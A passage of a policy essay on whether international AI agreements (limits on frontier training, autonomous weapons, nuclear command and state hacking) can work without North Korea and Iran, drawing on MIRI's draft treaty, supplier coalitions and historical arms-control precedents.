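MIRI sees superintelligence as more like smallpox. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They consider a single superintelligence built by an outsider as bad as a mass nuclear exchange. But smallpox could spread in any village, while a frontier training run needs thousands of chips that few countries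 can make, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about which countries have to sign.

### A treaty open to everyone

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch both wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that Docherty, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, says states can negotiate such a treaty in 15 months. After the Geneva conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about the subject would have to pursue it elsewhere, meaning in a forum where Russia has no veto.

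Supporters of a treaty accept that some powerful states would stay out, but they expect it to change those states' behaviour anyway by making a weapon disreputable and hard to sell. Their best evidence is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Iran and both Koreas never joined, but the number of countries making the mines fell from more than fifty to about a dozen, and members destroyed over 55 million mines. The United States announced in 2014 that it would keep its mines only for the defence of South Korea.

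A ban can also affect companies in countries that reject it. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped production in 2016 although the United States had not joined the 2008 treaty against them. The company blamed falling orders and the political climate.

These effects were weaker in wartime. The United States gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024. The effects also depend on voters, shareholders or foreign customers who dislike the weapon. North Korea's arms factories have no voters or shareholders to satisfy, and Russia, their main foreign customer, is unlikely to mind.

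Almost every country has joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 191 by Scher and colleagues' count. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. American alliances and the cost of a bomb explain part of that, but the treaty also helped by giving governments a way to reassure their neighbours. It did not stop the few that most wanted a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. Four failures in half a century is a respectable record for nuclear weapons, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, even one failure to contain it would be too many.

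### A coalition that shuts outsiders out

MIRI wants nearly universal membership eventually but would start without it. Under its draft agreement, members would keep AI hardware from non-members, which would limit what non-members can do and give them a reason to join.

| | Members | Countries outside |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips | normally approved, and tracked | normally refused |
| Buying other modern chips | unrestricted | only with permission |
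| Renting members' chips | allowed under monitoring | allowed under monitoring, though members could ban it |
| Selling AI services to members | allowed | members could ban imports |

The draft's restriction on other modern chips covers any made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which manufacturers have used since about 2011. That includes the processors in practically all phones and laptops on sale today. If members applied the rule to chips inside finished products, a country outside the coalition would need its permission to import an ordinary computer.

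In a separate essay, MIRI explains why it would put so much pressure on countries that stay out. Members have to pay to monitor every outsider, which small countries can least afford. Researchers may move to a non-member country to continue banned work, or a member may secretly move its own project there. Companies that ignore the rules can undercut those that obey them, so firms everywhere lobby against joining. MIRI therefore wants members to forbid their citizens from helping with banned research anywhere, and to pay former AI developers to work on something safer. It also proposes giving poorer members technical help and a share of the coalition's computing power.

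The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent. Its members agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They banned imports of those chemicals from non-members in 1990 and exports to non-members in 1993, and later stopped buying products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Non-members that met the limits could be exempted. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to pay for new equipment, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did. Iran joined in 1990 and North Korea in 1995, and every country had joined by 2009.

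The attraction grows as more countries join. A state gains by joining if

s × V + A ≥ C

where V is what full trade in AI chips and services is worth to it, s is the share of that trade the members control, A is any additional reward, and C is the cost of obeying the rules. With V = 20, C = 12 and no reward, a state joins once members control 60% of the trade. A reward of 4 brings that down to 40%. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

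For North Korea, V should include only trade that joining would open up. UN sanctions already forbid selling computers to North Korea, so the coalition's main benefit is worth nothing to it unless the Security Council changes those sanctions. Iran is in a similar position with American suppliers, but it could still hope to buy from China. Iran would lose that option if China joined the coalition and Iran did not.

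Giving up the old products also cost members of the ozone treaty fairly little, because chemical companies soon had substitutes to sell. An AI treaty would lack this advantage, since there is no substitute for a more capable AI model.

A coalition can also waive its rules for an important outsider. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates exports of nuclear technology, had required buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. In 2008, after the United States urged it to, the group exempted India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI coalition would face similar pressure if a country with a large market and many engineers stayed out.

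MIRI calls North Korea and Iran "good historical examples" of how to deal with countries that seek dangerous technology. The North Korean example gives its case little support, since the country built dozens of warheads despite heavy sanctions. MIRI's better argument is that North Korea could mine its own uranium and build its own reactor but can't make its own advanced chips.

### An agreement among suppliers

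If chips are what matters, the countries that make them could reach an agreement before anyone drafts a global treaty. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that the United States and China, as the two AI superpowers, should discuss limits before working on a global system. In 2024, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a club called Chips for Peace, in which countries in the chip supply chain would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI, and prevent outsiders from undercutting them.

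Scher and colleagues also outline a path, which they call hypothetical, that begins with the United States and China. The two countries would start by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. They would then tell each other about large training runs in advance. Other countries would join over time.

An agreement among suppliers does not require North Korea or Iran to sign, admit inspectors or change their views, because the rule applies to the companies they would have to buy from. Small groups also reach agreement faster than 128 governments that each have a veto.

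How well it works depends on what the refusing state is trying to get. To make its own advanced chips, a state needs lithography machines, fast memory and a modern factory. If each of those three groups of suppliers has a 10% chance of helping it, and they decide independently, the chance that all three do is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

To get finished chips, it needs only one willing seller. If ten countries with large stocks each have a 90% chance of stopping every illegal sale, the chance that nothing gets out is

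0.9^10 ≈ 35%.

An agreement among half a dozen suppliers could be almost enough on its own to prevent non-cooperative states from building their own chip industries. To stop smuggling, it would also have to include the countries where brokers resell servers, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

Taiwan makes most of the chips, but China does not accept it as a state that can sign treaties. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. They suggest that a similar arrangement could cover its chip factories.

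UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups, offers a model for reaching the resellers without waiting for them to sign an agreement. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, less than three months after A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology. It also required every state to introduce export controls and report to a committee. A similar resolution for AI could require states to keep records of who buys AI chips and to punish illegal resale.

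Almost all UN members have filed at least one report under Resolution 1540. Iran filed its first in 2005, but North Korea has never filed one. The committee can ask questions and arrange help, but it can't inspect or punish anyone. Several governments, including India's, complained that the Security Council's fifteen members were making laws for the whole world. The permanent members could agree on the resolution because it targeted terrorists and smugglers rather than any of them. A resolution on chip resale might pass for the same reason.

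### Preparing for the rules to fail

Some researchers would put less effort into controlling who may have AI and more into withstanding its misuse. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which systems exist gets less practical as more developers can build them. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in 2025 that nonproliferation is the wrong approach to most AI misuse. Dangerous abilities usually appear first in a few expensive models and later in cheaper ones, and she would use the time in between to prepare.

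Defence against hacking does not require North Korea's consent, or even proof that North Korea was responsible for an attack. A hospital that fixes the flaws in its software is safer from every hacker, including criminals whom no treaty would bind, and it remains safer if a treaty fails. This is a strong argument for defence against North Korea, whose hackers are already using AI.

Scher and colleagues think defence is worthwhile but insufficient. They say some attacks, possibly including biological ones, take far fewer resources to carry out than to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI might be able to attack important computer systems before anyone has secured them all. They also expect superintelligence to invent dangers that nobody has prepared for. Toner's period of preparation would not help against these, because it is useful only if people know roughly what is coming.

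Defence also depends on other countries more than it seems to, and some of the best defences are themselves agreements among suppliers. American prosecutors say North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 by sending false payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Weak security in Dhaka let the theft succeed despite strong security in New York. Similarly, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer wants part of a dangerous virus, but the customer can go to a company in another country that doesn't check.

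### What to offer a state that refuses

A coalition could offer North Korea or Iran three main things for accepting an AI rule: access to AI services, relief from sanctions, or a promise not to attack.

AI services have an advantage over chips as a reward because the supplier can withdraw them later. They would have some value to Iran, where students and companies can't legally use the leading American models. North Korea's government might accept help with medicine or farming, but it would be very unlikely to enter military questions into a system that foreigners can read. Sanctions relief is worth more to both countries, although the American withdrawal from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal has made such offers harder to believe.

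Promises of security have an even worse reputation in Pyongyang, largely because of Libya. Muammar Gaddafi agreed in December 2003 to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and let inspectors in. He benefited at first. According to 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011), he made a $10 billion deal with France and met its president in Paris in 2007. The paper also cites a South Korean newspaper report that Ban Ki-moon, then South Korea's foreign minister, went to Libya in 2005 to ask Gaddafi to persuade Kim Jong Il to disarm too. In March 2011, after Gaddafi had attacked an uprising, French jets were the first to bomb his forces. Rebels killed him that October.

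Within days of the first air strikes, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman said that Washington had disarmed Libya with "sweet words" such as "guarantee of security". Workers World, an American paper sympathetic to North Korea, quoted him in *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*. CFR, an American think tank, observed that American officials had used the phrase "Libya model" for the rewards of disarming, while North Korea now took it as a reason to keep its weapons at all costs.

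Kim Jong Un still makes the same argument. He said in a speech that the world "already knows well" what the United States does to a country it has disarmed (The Diplomat's *Kim Jong Un Says Denuclearization Is Off the Table for North Korea*, 2025). A week later his vice foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that giving up nuclear weapons would be "tantamount" to surrendering sovereignty (UN News' *Denuclearization ‘tantamount’ to surrendering sovereignty*, 2025). In March 2026 Kim rejected exchanging the weapons for economic benefits or security guarantees (KSL's *Kim Jong Un says North Korea's nuclear status is irreversible, threatens South*).

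Libya can't be the original reason for this policy. UPI (2004) reported that North Korea refused to follow Gaddafi's example only weeks after he announced he would disarm, when the rewards were still coming. Its spokesman called the idea "as foolish as expecting a shower from a clear sky". Western governments also say they attacked Gaddafi to protect civilians, with the Security Council's permission, and not because he had disarmed. That may be true, but it would not reassure a ruler who might one day face an uprising himself, because NATO probably would not have bombed Libya if Gaddafi had had nuclear weapons.

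None of this rules out an AI deal, because Kim's refusal is about weapons he already has. OPB's *North Korea’s Kim Jong Un ready to talk* (2025) reported that he said he would talk to Washington if it dropped its demand for denuclearisation. By June 2026 his government was aiming for arms reduction talks instead, according to The News International's *Kim Jong Un defends North Korea’s nuclear status* (2026). North Korea could promise not to train frontier models without giving up anything it has now, but a promise to stop using AI for hacking would cost it a lot of money.

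AI disarmament also differs from Libya's because a government that handed over an AI model could keep a copy. The United States flew Libya's centrifuge parts to Tennessee, so Gaddafi could not get them back. Keeping a copy would make a government less afraid of betrayal, and so make disarmament easier to accept, but the other side would get much less from the deal.

### The charge of double standards

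North Korea and Iran both say that powerful countries make rules for others and exempt themselves. Jaswant Singh, later India's foreign minister, made a similar complaint in 1998 when he called the Non-Proliferation Treaty "nuclear apartheid", because it let five countries keep their bombs and obliged them only to negotiate about disarmament.

AI has given the critics new arguments. Bot Mutiny, summarising the Guardian, reports that the United States and Israel have used AI to help choose targets for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. The Guardian gave no source for that figure. Several governments that worry most about Iran then resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva, while Iran supported or was open to one. An Iranian diplomat would understandably find lectures on responsible AI irritating. On the last day of the conference, Egypt's delegation shouted at the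 chair because several non-member countries had been excluded.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because nobody may build superintelligence and the United States and China would give up the most. Its procedures are much less equal. The executive council, at first just those two countries, could amend the treaty for all members. A surprise inspection would need the council's unanimous approval, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The two would also receive everything the inspectors learned about everyone else.

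The draft takes its surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Copying that rule would address much of the complaint, but it might also keep the two powers from signing.

As defenders of unequal rules argue, an unfair rule can still make weaker countries safer. Japan and South Korea, for example, would gain nothing if more countries joined North Korea in having nuclear weapons. But a coalition needs officials in Malaysia, Brazil and Indonesia to check shipments and report suspicious buyers, and they will probably do so less eagerly for a rule they see as hypocritical because it privileges other countries.

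### Whether China and Russia would restrain their partners

A patron can sometimes bring a reluctant state into a treaty. *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (Park and Kidron, 2026) notes that North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 under Soviet pressure. That pressure did not secure much compliance, and North Korea kept inspectors out for years afterward.

Park and Kidron think the outcome depended instead on whether a threatened neighbour would accept the losses of a war. Israel would, and it attacked nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran. South Korea would not, and in 1994 its president, Kim Young-sam, pleaded with Washington not to bomb North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. Fourteen years later he privately told an American diplomat that he regretted it. Their explanation fits all four nuclear programmes, but it is less useful for AI, because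 a neighbour can hardly threaten war over a computing cluster it can't find.

China and Russia now seem less willing to press North Korea than they were when they voted for UN sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association, Xi Jinping did not mention denuclearisation when he met Kim Jong Un in September 2025, and Russia already appears to accept North Korea's nuclear status. Russia also needs North Korean shells and workers for its war in Ukraine.

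Of the two patrons, China matters more to an agreement on frontier AI training. It makes AI chips, publishes some of the best open-weight models and shares a long border with North Korea. It would also have its own reason to enforce a ban on superintelligence, because a system that nobody could control would endanger China as much as the United States. It has no comparable reason to stop Iran from buying satellite pictures of American bases. Russia can veto UN Security Council resolutions and could pass on hardware, but it has to import advanced chips itself. An agreement on frontier training could therefore work if Russia were indifferent, but not if China resisted it, while an agreement on military drones would need both countries.

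### When outsiders make members leave

A few outsiders may destroy a treaty, even if they do little damage themselves, if members decide that it is too dangerous to keep obeying it. This has begun to happen to the landmine ban. After Russia laid mines across much of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all announced in 2025 that they were leaving. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, while members far from Russia stayed.

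The same could happen with autonomous weapons. If North Korea had drones that kept attacking after losing radio contact, South Korea, one of the countries that opposed a binding rule in Geneva, would be reluctant to give up its own. Portugal, which is far from North Korea, could sign without much worry.

When states banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war in 1925, many, including Britain and France, reserved the right to ignore the ban against an enemy that broke it. South Korea could join an autonomous weapons treaty on similar terms. It would have to keep such weapons ready, so the treaty would not eliminate them, but could still prevent their first use.

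Small-scale use by outsiders is less of a threat to a ban on frontier training. If Iran runs a downloaded model on two servers, American and Chinese developers lose nothing by staying within their limits. Research outside the coalition is more worrying because, MIRI warns, better methods could gradually reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model needs, though it expects this to take a country with few chips many years. Members that saw this happening might quit, and they would have to decide quickly whether to do so.

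### Which rule needs which states

These differences explain much of the quarrel over universality, because people on different sides often have different rules in mind.

| Rule | States that have to join | Without North Korea and Iran? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on frontier training | the United States, China, chip makers, and countries with large data centres | workable for some years |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | the main drone makers and pairs of hostile neighbours | useful, but members near them may refuse or leave |
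| Human control of nuclear weapons | the nine nuclear-armed states | Iran is not needed; without North Korea, its own risk remains |
| Ban on AI-assisted hacking by states | the states that do it | nearly useless against their hackers |

An agreement among suppliers suits frontier training. It would still make sense to widen the agreement later, because more countries will be able to train a given model as the compute needed falls. Suppliers would have a few years to do this.

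Only the nine nuclear-armed states can decide to keep people in charge of their nuclear command. A General Assembly majority can't force North Korea to do so, and six of the nine voted against the 2025 resolution. Three or four of them could still promise each other to keep people in charge. Each promise would reduce the danger on its own, so there is no reason to wait for North Korea to join.

Autonomous weapons are the best subject for a treaty open to all countries. Small countries buy and use drones too, and a common standard could affect manufacturers that want to export. The treaty would be more valuable if Iran joined, because Iran sells drones and has supplied Russia with thousands. Iran was open to a new protocol in Geneva, so it is worth finding out what it would sign.

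A treaty would help least against hacking. North Korea earns more from stealing cryptocurrency than other countries would plausibly offer it to stop, and its hackers can use AI models that are already public. A promise between the United States and China not to attack each other's hospitals would be valuable, but it would not protect hospitals from North Korea. AI companies can close hackers' accounts, cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze stolen money, and everyone else has to fix the vulnerabilities in their software.
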